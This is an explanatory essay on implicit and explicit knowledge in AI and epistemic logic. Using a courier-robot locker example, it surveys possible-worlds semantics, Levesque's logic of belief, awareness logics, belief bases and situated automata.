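# Implicit and explicit knowledge in AI: what a system's state encodes and what the system can compute

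## What does it mean to say that a machine knows something?

Engineers often explain a machine's behaviour by what the machine knows. A computer on a network stops resending a message because it knows that the message has arrived, or a robot takes the long way round because it knows that a door is locked. In the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and in distributed computing, the study of systems of communicating machines, set out to say exactly what such explanations mean, and they distinguished two senses of "know". A machine has *implicit knowledge* of a fact if the fact must be true given the machine's state, whether or not the machine can work it out. It has *explicit knowledge* of a fact if it stores the fact or can obtain it by a stated procedure within stated limits.

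### A robot and two lockers

Suppose a courier robot delivers parcels to lockers that come in pairs. Each locker has its own code, which is a prime number (a number above 1 divisible only by 1 and itself), and a label on each pair shows the product of the two codes. The robot scans a label and stores the number 3599 in a register, a small unit of memory. The only two primes whose product is 3599 are 59 and 61, so the register's contents determine both codes. They don't determine which code opens which locker, but a robot with both codes would need at most two tries. This robot, however, has no routine for factoring a number into primes, so it cannot open either locker without a lucky guess.

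The *state* of a machine is its condition at a given moment. The robot's state is the contents of its memory, including the register. The *environment* is whatever outside the machine matters to the analysis, here the lockers, their codes and the label. Because a system can have many parts, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call everything held inside a component its *local state*. They call the combination of all the local states and the state of the environment the *global state*.

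A *possible world* is one complete way things could go over time, consistent with what the analyst assumes about how the environment and the machine behave. In the locker case, what the robot knows depends heavily on these assumptions, called the *background constraints*. If codes did not have to be prime, a label reading 3599 could also belong to a pair with codes 1 and 3599. If the scanner sometimes misread labels, the number in the register would not establish anything about the lockers. The analyst supplies these constraints, and the robot need not contain any record of them. An analyst who gets them wrong will also be wrong about what the robot knows.

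In this literature, a *proposition* is a set of situations rather than a sentence. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, define a situation as a possible world at a given time, so the proposition "the codes are 59 and 61" is the set of all world-and-time pairs at which those are the codes. Implicit knowledge can then be defined by comparing sets. The codes are 59 and 61 in every situation in which the register holds 3599, so a register holding 3599 carries the information that those are the codes.

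"The codes are 59 and 61" is easy to confuse with "3599 is 59 times 61", but only the first statement is contingent. In some other worlds the codes are 53 and 67, and the label reads 3551. A register holding 3599 rules those worlds out, so it carries information about these particular lockers. The arithmetic statement is true in every world, so it rules nothing out, and every state carries it, including the state of a robot that has never scanned a label. In the implicit sense of "know", any machine therefore knows all of arithmetic. This is an instance of *logical omniscience*, the property of knowing every logical consequence of what one knows.

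It is natural to say that the robot is stuck because it has not done some arithmetic. A description in terms of possible worlds cannot represent this, because it assumes from the start that the robot knows the result. More facts about the lockers would not help either, since no uncertainty about the codes remains, and what the robot needs is to carry out a computation.

The computation is trivial for a number as small as 3599. A robot that could divide would try the primes in order and reach 59 on its seventeenth attempt. Fischer and Zuck (1987), in *Relative Knowledge and Belief*, give the same example with large numbers. An agent that holds a number n implicitly knows its prime factors, since n determines them uniquely, but the agent has no feasible way to find them because no efficient factoring algorithm is known. Modern cryptography depends on computations being infeasible in this way.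 Someone who intercepts an encrypted message without the key may implicitly know its contents, but as Halpern, Moses and Vardi remark in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, this knowledge would probably be of no practical use.

### The psychologists' "implicit"

Psychologists use the same two terms differently. For them, explicit knowledge is what a person can recall and put into words when asked, and implicit knowledge is what a person has but cannot articulate. A cook who can turn an egg without breaking the yolk may be unable to say which cues guide the movement. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that they could not state. In a series of experiments, Arthur Reber showed people strings of letters such as "aaba", some of which followed an artificial grammar while others were random. He had them sort the strings and told them after each guess whether it was correct. People who then sorted new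 strings consistently but could not report a rule counted as having implicit knowledge of one.

Knowledge of this sort guides people's actions, such as the wrist movement and the sorting. The robot doesn't use the number in its register at the locker door, yet it still has implicit knowledge of the codes in the computer scientist's sense. Conversely, computer science would count each verdict that Reber's subjects gave on a new string as explicit knowledge, because some procedure in them produced it on demand, whether or not they could describe that procedure. The meaning of "implicit knowledge" has shifted even within computer science. Fagin and colleagues use it for what the components of a system could deduce if they pooled all their information.

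### Automata, safes and telephone numbers

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes proposed to explain "can", "causes" and "knows" by treating the world as a system of interacting finite automata. A finite automaton is an idealised machine with a limited number of states. Its next state depends only on its present state and the signals it receives. For example, a person in a room might be one automaton and the rest of the room another.

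McCarthy and Hayes's account of "can" is the most developed. It says that an automaton can bring about a result if some sequence of signals, chosen by us and sent in place of the automaton's own output, would lead to that result. By this test the courier robot can open both lockers, since some sequence of key presses opens them. McCarthy and Hayes saw that the test ignores what the agent knows. A man cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he does not know it, although he could dial those digits. Their remedy, worked out for a combination safe, adds a term for the person's *idea* of the combination. The person knows the combination when that idea equals the actual combination, and only then is a plan that depends on it feasible. The robot has the product of two codes in memory but has no idea, in this sense, of either code.

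They offer only what they call tentative ideas about belief. Rather than define what it is for an automaton to believe something, they start from a rule, chosen by the analyst, that pairs states of the automaton with propositions it is to count as believing, and they test the rule as a whole. They ask whether the resulting beliefs are consistent and correct, whether new beliefs arise as logical consequences of old ones, whether true propositions about neighbouring automata cause the automaton to believe them, and whether it does what it believes it should do. A rule that passes all these tests would be a reasonable notion of belief. A single ascription means nothing on its own, because somebody can always construct a rule that makes it true. An analyst could stipulate that a register holding 3599 counts as the belief that the codes are 59 and 61, but this rule fails the last test, because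 the robot never does what a courier with that belief ought to do.

The paper also lists three senses in which a program can achieve a goal, and they are useful for the locker case. In the weakest sense, there is some subprogram that would achieve the goal if it were in memory and had control, though the program need not know of it. A routine that enters 59 at one door and 61 at the other meets this condition. A stronger sense requires that the subprogram's success follow from information in memory, by a proof the program can check. A robot that could multiply and had stored the rule about labels would qualify, because it could confirm that 59 and 61 are the codes if given them as candidates. The strongest sense requires that the program's own problem-solving procedure find the subprogram once it has the goal. The robot fails this condition, and being able to multiply would not help it much.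 The register's contents are the same whether the robot can find the codes or only check them.

### Knowledge as something an observer ascribes

Allen Newell gave a different answer in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published as a journal article in 1982. Engineers can describe the same computer at several levels, as electrical circuits, as logic gates, or as a program that manipulates symbols. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) adds a level above the program, where a system is described only by its goals, the actions open to it and what it knows. Behaviour at this level follows one law, the principle of rationality, under which an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Knowledge is then whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that this law yields the agent's behaviour.

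Newell deliberately left out of the definition any account of how the machine is built. He argues that no finite structure in memory could *be* the knowledge. In a chess position, for example, a good player can act on whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it could next move, and whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook were lost. The player can also act on indefinitely many other facts, and an observer who does not know how the player's mind works cannot say in advance where the list ends. The player has a symbol system, meaning data together with the processes that operate on it, which generates such facts as they become relevant.

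This leads Newell to accept a view that philosophers had mostly rejected, that an agent who knows a set of logical expressions also knows everything that anyone can infer from them. The standard objection is that people do not know all the consequences of the axioms they accept. Newell grants this and replies that the knowledge level is only a "radically incomplete" approximation. It works well for predicting that a man will find the bedroom in his own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic will add up a column of figures, but poorly for predicting what a student will make of new axioms after a few minutes with them. Where it fails, one has to look at the symbols and processes at the level below.

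The locker robot is one of the failures, and it is awkward because two parts of Newell's account imply different answers about whether it knows the codes. Judged by its behaviour, the robot does not know them, because it has the goal of opening the lockers and can press the keys, yet does nothing. But Newell also says that ascribing the knowledge associated with a structure means ascribing whatever the *observer* can know from that structure, and an observer who knows the labelling rule and can factor will get 59 and 61 from the register at once. Calling the theory an approximation is a fair general defence, but it does not settle which answer to give about the robot.

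### Two approaches to machine knowledge

*Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein 1985) contrasts two ways of tying knowledge to a machine's state. In the first, which Rosenschein describes as the usual view in AI, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence of a formal language with a fixed meaning, or if such a sentence can be derived by rules of logic from others that the state encodes. He called this the approach of *interpreted symbolic structures*. The machine starts with sentences from its designer, adds more as its sensors report, and draws conclusions from them, including conclusions about what to do. According to Rosenschein and Kaelbling, the attraction is that the machine has access to far more beliefs than the designer could have written down. But a robot that must react continuously to its surroundings often does not have time to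 derive what it needs from a store of sentences, or to keep that store up to date. A courier robot built this way would hold a sentence giving the number on the label and another stating the rule about labels, and would know the codes if it also held, or could derive, "the codes are 59 and 61".

Rosenschein's own proposal, *situated automata*, analyses knowledge as a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment over time. The analyst uses logic to describe the machine, but the machine itself need not contain any sentences or formulas. It can know the codes just by holding 3599 in a register, so long as the background constraints guarantee that the register holds that value only when the codes are 59 and 61. Fagin and colleagues, who adopt this approach, acknowledge that knowledge in this sense is external. A designer can use it to reason about a system, but a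 component cannot use it to answer questions.

In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella treats interpreted symbolic structures as a case of explicit knowledge and situated automata as a case of implicit knowledge. Situated automata fit implicit knowledge exactly, but whether stored sentences fit explicit knowledge depends on what "derive" means. If the robot's memory contains sentences stating the number on the label, the rule about labels and the axioms of arithmetic, there is a derivation of "the codes are 59 and 61" from those sentences. If the existence of a derivation is enough for knowledge, the robot knows the codes but still cannot open the door. If the robot must be able to produce the derivation, what it knows depends on its inference procedure as much as on the sentences it stores.

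## What does a machine know if its knowledge is stored as sentences?

Since the 1980s logicians have given several incompatible answers to the question of how far a machine's knowledge extends beyond the sentences it stores.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I* (1982) contains the clearest statement of the approach of interpreted symbolic structures, which he called the *knowledge representation hypothesis*. *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (Rapaport 2004) reproduces two versions of it. According to the more careful version, any intelligent process in a machine will contain structures that people looking at it from outside would readily read as statements of what the whole process knows. Regardless of how anyone reads them, these structures also play "a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge.

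Suppose a programmer leaves the line "the codes are 59 and 61" as a comment in the courier robot's program. Anyone who opens the file can read it, but no instruction uses it, so by Smith's standard it isn't part of what the robot knows. The metal strip in an old thermostat also fails the standard. It switches the heating on and off by bending, but nobody would naturally read it as a statement about the room. By "formal" Smith means that the process responds only to the shape of its sentences. If someone replaced the word "locker" with "xyz" everywhere in the robot's memory and program, the robot would behave exactly as before. The designer, or whoever else interprets the machine, supplies the meaning.

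The hypothesis is bold as a claim about every intelligent machine, and Rosenschein's situated automata don't store sentences that drive their behaviour. This section relies only on a weaker reading, in which any such sentences a machine does store are part of what it knows. Neither reading determines which unstored sentences the machine also knows.

### Omniscient believers and bare lists

The most generous policy is to add every sentence that follows from the stored ones. This policy follows from the standard semantics for knowledge and belief, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, an agent knows A if A is true in all possible worlds compatible with what the agent knows, and belief is defined in the same form. Hintikka wrote that to ascribe an attitude to someone is to divide the possible worlds into those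 in accordance with the attitude and those incompatible with it (quoted in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*).

An agent whose beliefs are modeled with possible worlds is logically omniscient. Suppose it believes p and "if p then q". Both are true in every world compatible with its beliefs. Possible worlds obey the laws of logic, so q is also true in each of those worlds, and the agent believes q. The agent also believes every tautology, such as "p or not p", because tautologies are true in every possible world. The courier robot implicitly knows all of arithmetic for the same reason. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, point out that omniscience is harmless in some applications but a serious problem in others, such as the analysis of attackers who cannot factor large numbers.

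The opposite policy is to add nothing to the stored sentences. In what Halpern and Pucella call the syntactic approach, the analyst lists the sentences that the agent knows in each possible world, and the agent knows a sentence exactly when it is on the list. The agent is no longer logically omniscient, but knowing one sentence also no longer implies knowing any other. A list can contain "p or q" without containing "q or p". Hector Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, objected to syntactic accounts partly for this reason, since the two sentences make the same claim about the world. The difference does matter for a machine that retrieves sentences by matching strings of characters, which might answer a question phrased one way and fail to answer it phrased the other way. But that is a fact about the retrieval program, and a theory of belief that cannot abstract from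 it does little more than list the contents of the machine's memory.

### Levesque's two operators

Hintikka had mentioned, without favouring it, a reading on which his operator covers what *follows* from an agent's knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Levesque adopted this reading for his implicit belief operator, L, and added an operator B for explicit belief, meaning what the agent actively holds to be true. He wrote of belief rather than knowledge, so the stored sentences can be false.

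A possible world makes every sentence either true or false. A *situation*, in Levesque's sense, may support a sentence's truth, its falsity, neither or both. (Rosenschein and Kaelbling's situations are never incomplete or contradictory in this way.) Some of the situations in a model are candidates, meaning that any of them could be the actual one as far as the agent's explicit beliefs go. The clauses are as follows.

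- For each atomic sentence p, the analyst stipulates which situations support its truth and which support its falsity. The two groups may overlap, and some situations may belong to neither.
- A situation supports the truth of "not A" when it supports the falsity of A, and the falsity of "not A" when it supports the truth of A.
- A situation supports the truth of "A or C" when it supports the truth of at least one of the two, and its falsity when it supports the falsity of both. The clause for "and" is the mirror image.
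- BA is true when every candidate supports the truth of A.
- LA is true when A is true in every possible world compatible with at least one candidate. A world is compatible with a situation if it makes true everything whose truth the situation supports, and makes false everything whose falsity it supports.

BA and LA are false when these conditions fail, even in a situation that leaves other sentences undecided. A formula is *valid* if it is true in every possible world of every model. "p implies q" abbreviates "not p, or q".

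The order of the alternatives in "p or q" doesn't matter in these clauses, so B treats "p or q" and "q or p" alike. But B need not be closed under implication. Let p be "the left locker is full" and q be "the parcel goes in the right locker", and suppose there are two candidates. One is an ordinary incomplete situation that supports the truth of both p and q. The other supports both the truth and the falsity of p and leaves q undecided.

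| Sentence | Ordinary candidate | Contradictory candidate | Explicit belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | supports it | supports it | yes |
| p implies q | supports it, because it supports q | supports it, because it supports "not p" | yes |
| q | supports it | does not support it | no |

So Bp, B(p implies q) and not-Bq are all true, but the agent still believes q implicitly. No possible world is compatible with the contradictory candidate, because no world makes p both true and false, and q is true in every world compatible with the ordinary candidate. In general, an agent implicitly believes everything it explicitly believes, as well as all the logical consequences of its implicit beliefs.

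An agent can fail to explicitly believe a tautology. If a candidate situation makes p neither true nor false, the agent does not explicitly believe "p or not p". An agent can also explicitly believe both p and "not p" without explicitly believing every other sentence, even though in ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

Implicit belief depends on what the stored sentences mean, whereas implicit knowledge depends on what the machine's state guarantees about the world. If the scanner misread a label and the robot stored a false sentence as a result, the robot would implicitly believe whatever followed from that sentence, but its state would guarantee none of it. The robot that has only a number in a register implicitly knows the codes, but it has no implicit or explicit beliefs about the lockers because it stores no sentences.

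### The cost of the two kinds of belief

Levesque wanted a logic that a program could use, and his main theorem compares how long it takes to test for the two kinds of belief. It concerns a knowledge base (a store of sentences that a program consults) and a query, with lengths m and n. Both are in *conjunctive normal form*, meaning that they consist of clauses joined by "and", where each clause consists of atomic sentences or their negations joined by "or". Belief in the knowledge base brings *implicit* belief in the query exactly when the knowledge base implies the query in ordinary logic. Deciding whether it does is co-NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems for which a "no" has a short proof. Here the proof is an assignment of true and false to the atomic sentences that satisfies the knowledge base and violates the query. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst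 cases, and a hundred atomic sentences have more than 10^30 possible assignments. Deciding whether belief in the knowledge base brings *explicit* belief in the query takes O(mn) time, which is at most proportional to the product of the two lengths.

For each clause of the query, the fast test looks for a stored clause whose parts all occur in it. It answers "yes" only if it finds one for every clause of the query. We can see why this is correct by supposing that one query clause has no match. Then every stored clause has some part that the query clause lacks. If we pick one such part from each stored clause, the situation that supports exactly those parts supports the whole knowledge base but not the query. This situation is allowed even if the chosen parts contradict one another, because situations can be contradictory.

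Suppose the knowledge base consists of "p" and "not p, or q". The query "q, or not p, or r" passes because it contains every part of the second stored clause. The query "q" fails, although it follows from the two clauses together. The test never combines stored clauses into a new one, which is the step that makes ordinary implication slow to compute and is most of what people mean by reasoning. A courier robot limited to such explicit beliefs would answer quickly but could not apply the simplest "if" rule to a fact in its memory. The speed also depends on the form of the sentences. A program can rewrite any sentence in conjunctive normal form without changing what the agent explicitly believes, but the result may be exponentially longer than the original.

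### Perfect reasoning in a weaker logic

*Levesque - belief and awareness* (1994) lists four objections to the logic. It has no quantifiers such as "every locker", though Gerhard Lakemeyer later added them. It seems to have no place for beliefs about beliefs. Situations are, if anything, more mysterious than possible worlds. The logic also still makes unrealistic predictions in some cases about how well agents reason.

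The last objection is the most serious. An agent is aware of p if it explicitly believes "p or not p", which means that every candidate supports either the truth or the falsity of p. If the agent is aware of all the atomic sentences in a tautology, then every candidate supports the tautology, however long it is, and the agent explicitly believes it. Levesque's agents can therefore fail to believe a tautology only if they are unaware of some atomic sentence in it.

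In this logic, an agent can explicitly believe p and "p implies q" without explicitly believing q only if some situation it considers possible supports both p and "not p". This is because anyone who explicitly believes p and "p implies q" must also explicitly believe "q, or else both p and not p". But a robot that has not yet combined two stored sentences is not treating it as possible that the left locker is both full and not full. The logic correctly allows the robot to lack the belief in q, but it gives the wrong explanation. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern 1985) extended the logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. According to the full version of the paper (1988), this extension rules out explicit belief in a contradiction. Without contradictory situations, an agent that believes p and "p implies q" must once again believe q.

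*A nonstandard approach to the logical omniscience problem* (1995) later made the complaint precise. It replaces ordinary possible worlds with models of a nonstandard propositional logic called NPL, a relative of relevance logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. It proves that agents in the structures Levesque and Lakemeyer used are perfect reasoners in NPL, in that they draw every conclusion this weaker logic permits, without error or computational effort.

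The result may not matter much to a designer, since perfect reasoning in the weaker logic takes little computation when the sentences are in conjunctive normal form. It is a more serious problem if the logic is meant to describe machines or people with limited resources. A theorem prover given one second will usually manage a two-step inference and fail at a two-million-step one. Levesque's believers fail at both, and no single weaker logic can distinguish the two inferences by their length. Later logics of limited belief therefore replace the single operator B with a series of operators, each allowing more effort than the one before.

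### Sentences plus incomplete rules

*A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) attributes the limits on an agent's beliefs to its reasoning rather than to the worlds it considers. In this *deduction model*, an agent has an initial set of sentences in an internal language and a deduction process that derives some of their logical consequences, but not necessarily all. The agent believes exactly what its deduction rules yield from the initial sentences.

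In Konolige's model, most of the difficulties so far become choices about rules. If the agent has a rule that turns "p or q" into "q or p", then it believes both or neither. If it has modus ponens, the rule that derives q from p and "p implies q", then it believes q whenever it believes the other two. Without this or an equivalent rule, it may not believe q. An analyst can find such rules by reading the program. Konolige also specifies that the derivations use the machine's own logical system, which Rosenschein's definition leaves open.

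But limiting the robot's rules does not limit how long it can spend applying them. Suppose the robot stores the number on the label and the fact that it is the product of two prime codes. It has one rule for multiplying any two primes and another for concluding, when a product matches the label, that those primes are the codes. Since its beliefs are everything the rules would eventually yield, they include "the codes are 59 and 61". They would also include the codes if the number had six hundred digits and finding them took longer than the age of the universe. The analyst can weaken the rules, for instance by restricting them to small numbers, but has to decide case by case how far to weaken them. The later theory of algorithmic knowledge instead defines what the machine knows by the answer its procedure returns.

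### Awareness

The second logic of Fagin and Halpern, the logic of general awareness, uses ordinary possible worlds and doesn't need contradictory situations. It gives each agent a set of sentences that the agent is aware of at each world, and the analyst may put any sentences into this set. An agent implicitly believes a sentence if it is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, and explicitly believes it if the agent is also aware of it. An agent can therefore explicitly believe p and "p implies q" without explicitly believing q, because q is not in its awareness set.

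The logic is simpler, but it places fewer constraints on explicit belief. An agent may be aware of "p and q" but not of "q and p", so the objection to bare lists applies again. Halpern and Pucella prove that the resemblance to a list is exact. For any finite list of sentences, we can build a model in which the agent considers no world possible and the awareness set is the list. The agent implicitly believes every sentence, because there is no world in which any of them fails, so its explicit beliefs are exactly the sentences on the list. Requiring the agent to consider at least one world possible makes its explicit beliefs consistent with one another, and requiring the actual world to be among the possible ones makes them true, but even then no law connects one explicit belief with another.

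Whether a belief counts as explicit therefore depends on what "aware" means. It could mean having the concepts a sentence uses. In that case, a robot that can represent 59, 61 and locker codes is aware of the sentence "the codes are 59 and 61". Since the robot also believes the sentence implicitly, it counts as believing it explicitly, even though it has never found the codes. "Aware" could also mean being able to work out whether the sentence is true. This gives the right answer about the robot, but only because the analyst has already used some other method to find out what the robot can compute.

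Recent work no longer equates explicit belief with implicit belief plus awareness. Giordani's *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* rejects the equation and offers a different semantics. In the logic of *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), explicit knowledge requires both implicit knowledge and awareness, but the two together are not enough. An agent that explicitly knows something also explicitly knows that it does, but an agent that lacks a piece of explicit knowledge may not explicitly know that it lacks it. This suits machines, which seldom record what information they lack. Yet an agent that is aware of every proposition still explicitly knows everything it knows implicitly, so the logic limits what an agent is aware of but still assumes that it reasons perfectly within those limits.

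Fagin and Halpern's third logic, of local reasoning, treats an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs. A robot's route planner might record the east corridor as open while its cleaning schedule lists it as closed. The robot then believes each claim in one frame of mind but does not believe their conjunction in any. Its implicit beliefs come from pooling the clusters, which here contradict each other. Many large programs store their data in separate parts, and a contradiction between two parts need not affect either until some routine combines them.

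### Belief bases

Research on how a machine should revise its beliefs led to a more favourable view of plain lists. This field distinguishes a *belief base*, a finite set of explicit beliefs, from a *belief set*, which also contains all their logical consequences. According to the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), belief sets give theorists mathematical precision, while bases make it possible to trace a belief to its source and control changes closely. Suppose one robot stores p and q, and another stores p and "p implies q". The two pairs have the same consequences, so the robots have the same belief set. Now both learn that p was a mistake and delete it. The first still has q, but the second has lost its only ground for q. Machines with the same implicit beliefs can therefore differ after the same correction, and their belief set can't explain why because it doesn't distinguish stored sentences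 from derived ones.

*In Praise of Belief Bases* (Lorini, 2018) builds a logic of explicit and implicit belief from belief bases, which are sets of sentences. In the usual semantics, the analyst posits which worlds an agent considers possible, and Lorini objects that this does not explain where those worlds come from. His logic derives them from the agent's belief base. A state consists of a belief base for each agent and the atomic facts that are true. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if and only if the sentence is in its base. It considers a state possible if that state makes every sentence in its base true. It implicitly believes whatever is true in all the states that it considers possible and that are compatible with the agents' *common ground*, the information they all commonly believe.

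Lorini's example can be illustrated with two courier robots. Their common ground is "p implies q", where p is "the left locker is full" and q is "the parcel goes in the right locker". Robot 1 stores p and the sentence that robot 2 explicitly believes p. Robot 2 stores only p. Neither stores q. In every state that robot 1 considers possible, p is true, and so q is true by the common ground. Robot 1 therefore implicitly believes q, and robot 2 does so for the same reason. In every state that robot 1 considers possible, robot 2 also stores p and therefore implicitly believes q. So robot 1 implicitly believes that robot 2 implicitly believes q, although neither robot stores that sentence.

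In Lorini's logic, implicit beliefs are consistent, include all tautologies and obey modus ponens, and whatever an agent believes explicitly it also believes implicitly. Explicit belief has no further laws. An agent with p and q in its base need not explicitly believe "p and q", and one with "p or q" need not explicitly believe "q or p". Lorini presents this as an advantage over Levesque's logic, in which explicit beliefs do combine under "and". The complaint about word order has less force against Lorini, because explicit belief in his logic represents only the contents of memory, and implicit belief covers all the reasoning. But the logic has no category between what a machine has stored and everything that follows from it. Two robots with the same base and common ground have the same explicit and implicit beliefs, even if one can apply modus ponens in a microsecond and the other cannot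 apply it at all.

Lorini's follow-up, *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018), translates the logic of belief bases into the logic of general awareness, with only a polynomial increase in the length of formulas. Belief bases therefore add no expressive power to awareness logic. Their advantage is that a designer can specify the possible worlds just by writing down what each robot stores and what all the robots take for granted.

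The same construction extends to groups. In *Graded Distributed Belief*, Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) attach a weight to each stored sentence and form a group's base by adding up its members' weights. The strength of a group's implicit belief depends on how much weight the group could delete and still deduce it. In their example, a committee agrees that a project deserves funding exactly when its idea is innovative and its consortium is of high standing. Suppose each member holds this criterion with weight 3, Ann believes with weight 2 that the idea is innovative, and Bob believes with weight 4 that the consortium is of high standing. Together, Ann and Bob implicitly believe that the project deserves funding, though neither could deduce this alone. Their conclusion survives any deletion of weight 1 but not the deletion of Ann's belief, so its strength is 1. Cath and John each reject one of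 the two merits with weight 2. Either rejection is enough to conclude that the project does not deserve funding, so undoing that conclusion requires deleting both, a total weight of 4, and its strength is 3.

If all four sit on one committee, their pooled base is inconsistent. Restoring consistency requires deletions with a total weight of 4, which Lorini and Rozplokhas use to measure how far the members disagree. Deciding whether a formula of their logic can be true is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

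## How can a machine carry knowledge without storing any sentence?

Suppose a sensor on a parcel locker outputs only a single bit, 1 when the locker is full and 0 when it is empty. An engineer can rely on a 1 from this sensor as much as on a stored sentence such as "the left locker is full". A theory that starts from stored sentences ascribes no knowledge to the sensor, because the sensor stores none. In the situated-automata approach, a value carries whatever information is true every time the value occurs, so the sensor's 1 carries the information that the locker is full. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, point out that knowledge in this sense can satisfy the laws of S5, the standard logic of knowledge, in a machine that stores no formulas.

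### From values to propositions

The 1990 report by Rosenschein and Kaelbling builds up the definition in steps.

1. A *location* is anything that can be in different states over time, such as a wire, a register or the inside of a locker. Two locations a and b together form a compound location [a,b], whose value is the pair of their values.
2. A *world* w gives every location a value at every time. The value of location a at time t in world w is w(a,t), so a world is a complete trajectory of values.
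3. Many such trajectories could never happen. The background constraints select the ones that could, and these form the set W of possible worlds.
4. A situation is again a possible world at a given time, written (w,t), and a proposition is a set of situations. One proposition *implies* another if every situation in the first is also in the second.
5. M_a(v) is the set of all situations in which location a has the value v.
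6. A location a with value v *carries the information that p* if M_a(v) implies p.

Suppose two lockers each have a sensor. Location a holds the left sensor's bit, and location b holds the right sensor's. Both bits also feed an AND gate, whose output c is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. If the sensors and gate never fail and nobody moves any parcels, there are four possible worlds.

| World | Left locker | Right locker | a | b | c |
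|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | full | full | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w2 | full | empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w3 | empty | full | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w4 | empty | empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing changes over time in this example, so we can leave out the times and treat propositions as sets of worlds. Then M_a(1) is {w1, w2}. The left locker is full in both worlds, so a 1 at location a carries the information that the left locker is full. It carries no information about the right locker, which is full in w1 and empty in w2.

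The subscript in M_a matters because the same value can carry different information at different locations. A 0 at a carries the information that the left locker is empty, but a 0 at c carries only the information that at least one locker is empty. Different values can also carry the same information. If we added an inverter that turned a's 1 into a 0, that 0 would also carry the information that the left locker is full.

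### Why this kind of knowledge obeys S5

Let K(a,p) stand for "location a carries the information that p". This is itself a proposition, true in some situations and false in others. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a set of reviews, Rapaport lists four principles that K satisfies in the 1986 theory. Each has a short proof. In all four, v is a's value in the situation under discussion.

- **Truth:** if K(a,p), then p. The present situation is one in which a has the value v, so it belongs to M_a(v). If p is true throughout M_a(v), it is true in the present situation.
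- **Closure under implication:** if K(a,p) and K(a, p implies q), then K(a,q). Both p and "p implies q" are true in every situation in M_a(v), so q is true in every one of them too.
- **Positive introspection:** if K(a,p), then K(a, K(a,p)). Location a has the same value v in every situation in M_a(v), so if this value carries the information that p in one of them, it does so in all of them.
- **Negative introspection:** if not K(a,p), then K(a, not K(a,p)). If v does not carry the information that p, then K(a,p) is false in every situation in which a has the value v.

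The proofs of the last two principles don't require a machine that examines itself, though the principles' names suggest one. When the gate's output c is 0, c does not carry the information that the left locker is full. By negative introspection, c carries the information that it does not carry this. The principle holds without any part of the gate monitoring what information is missing, because the value at c determines what information c carries. For the same reason, every location carries the information that it has the value it has, which Rapaport calls a principle of self-awareness.

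Every M_a(v) implies any proposition that is true in every situation, so every location carries that proposition. A machine therefore knows all of arithmetic in the implicit sense. Philosophers have objected to S5 as an account of human knowledge, partly because people do not know all the consequences of what they know and are often unaware of their own ignorance. Fagin and colleagues accept that closure and negative introspection may be controversial for other notions of knowledge, but they see no such controversy about the notion defined here, and the proofs support their view.

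### How a circuit combines and loses information

The information in a compound location is the intersection of the information in its parts:

M_[a,b]([u,v]) = M_a(u) ∩ M_b(v)

If the value u at location a carries the information that p, and the value v at location b carries the information that q, then the pair carries the information that both p and q are true. Rosenschein and Kaelbling call this property *spatial monotonicity*. It holds because the compound location [a,b] has the value [u,v] in exactly the situations that belong to both M_a(u), the set where a has the value u, and M_b(v), the set where b has the value v. Since p is true throughout the first set and q throughout the second, both are true throughout the intersection. A designer can therefore build two subsystems separately and rely on each one's information after joining them.

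Under the strict definition, a second location can add information but can never cancel any. This would not hold if values only made facts probable. A closed door might make it 90% likely that a locker is full, but a closed door together with a weight reading of zero makes that very unlikely.

The table below applies the definition to several parts of the locker circuit.

| Location and value | Possible worlds | Strongest information about the lockers |
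|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | w1, w2 | the left one is full |
| [a,b] = [1,0] | w2 | the left one is full and the right one is empty |
| c = 1 | w1 | both are full |
| c = 0 | w2, w3, w4 | at least one is empty |
| [a,c] = [1,0] | w2 | the left one is full and the right one is empty |
| [a,c] = [0,0] | w3, w4 | the left one is empty |

When the gate outputs 1, no information about the inputs is lost, because only one pair of inputs produces a 1. Three pairs produce a 0, so a 0 doesn't show which of them occurred. Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, describe this as a form of forgetting. If one input value carries the information that p, another carries the information that q, and a component turns both into the same output, that output carries only the information that p or q.

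A later part of the machine can sometimes recover what the gate lost. Suppose it receives a and c but not b. If a is 1 and c is 0, then a rules out w3 and w4, and c rules out w1, so only w2 remains. Together, a and c carry the information that the right locker is empty, though neither carries it alone. If a is 0, the gate outputs 0 whatever the right sensor reports, so the pair does not show what is in the right locker.

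*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) uses the term *distributed knowledge* for what the members of a group could deduce by pooling what they know. In the book's example, Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob does not love Carol. Together they have distributed knowledge that Bob loves Susan. The members of a group can be people, robots or the wires in a computer. The book admits that it may seem strange to think of a wire as knowing facts but argues that it is useful to do so. The calculations are the same whether or not "know" is the right word for a wire.

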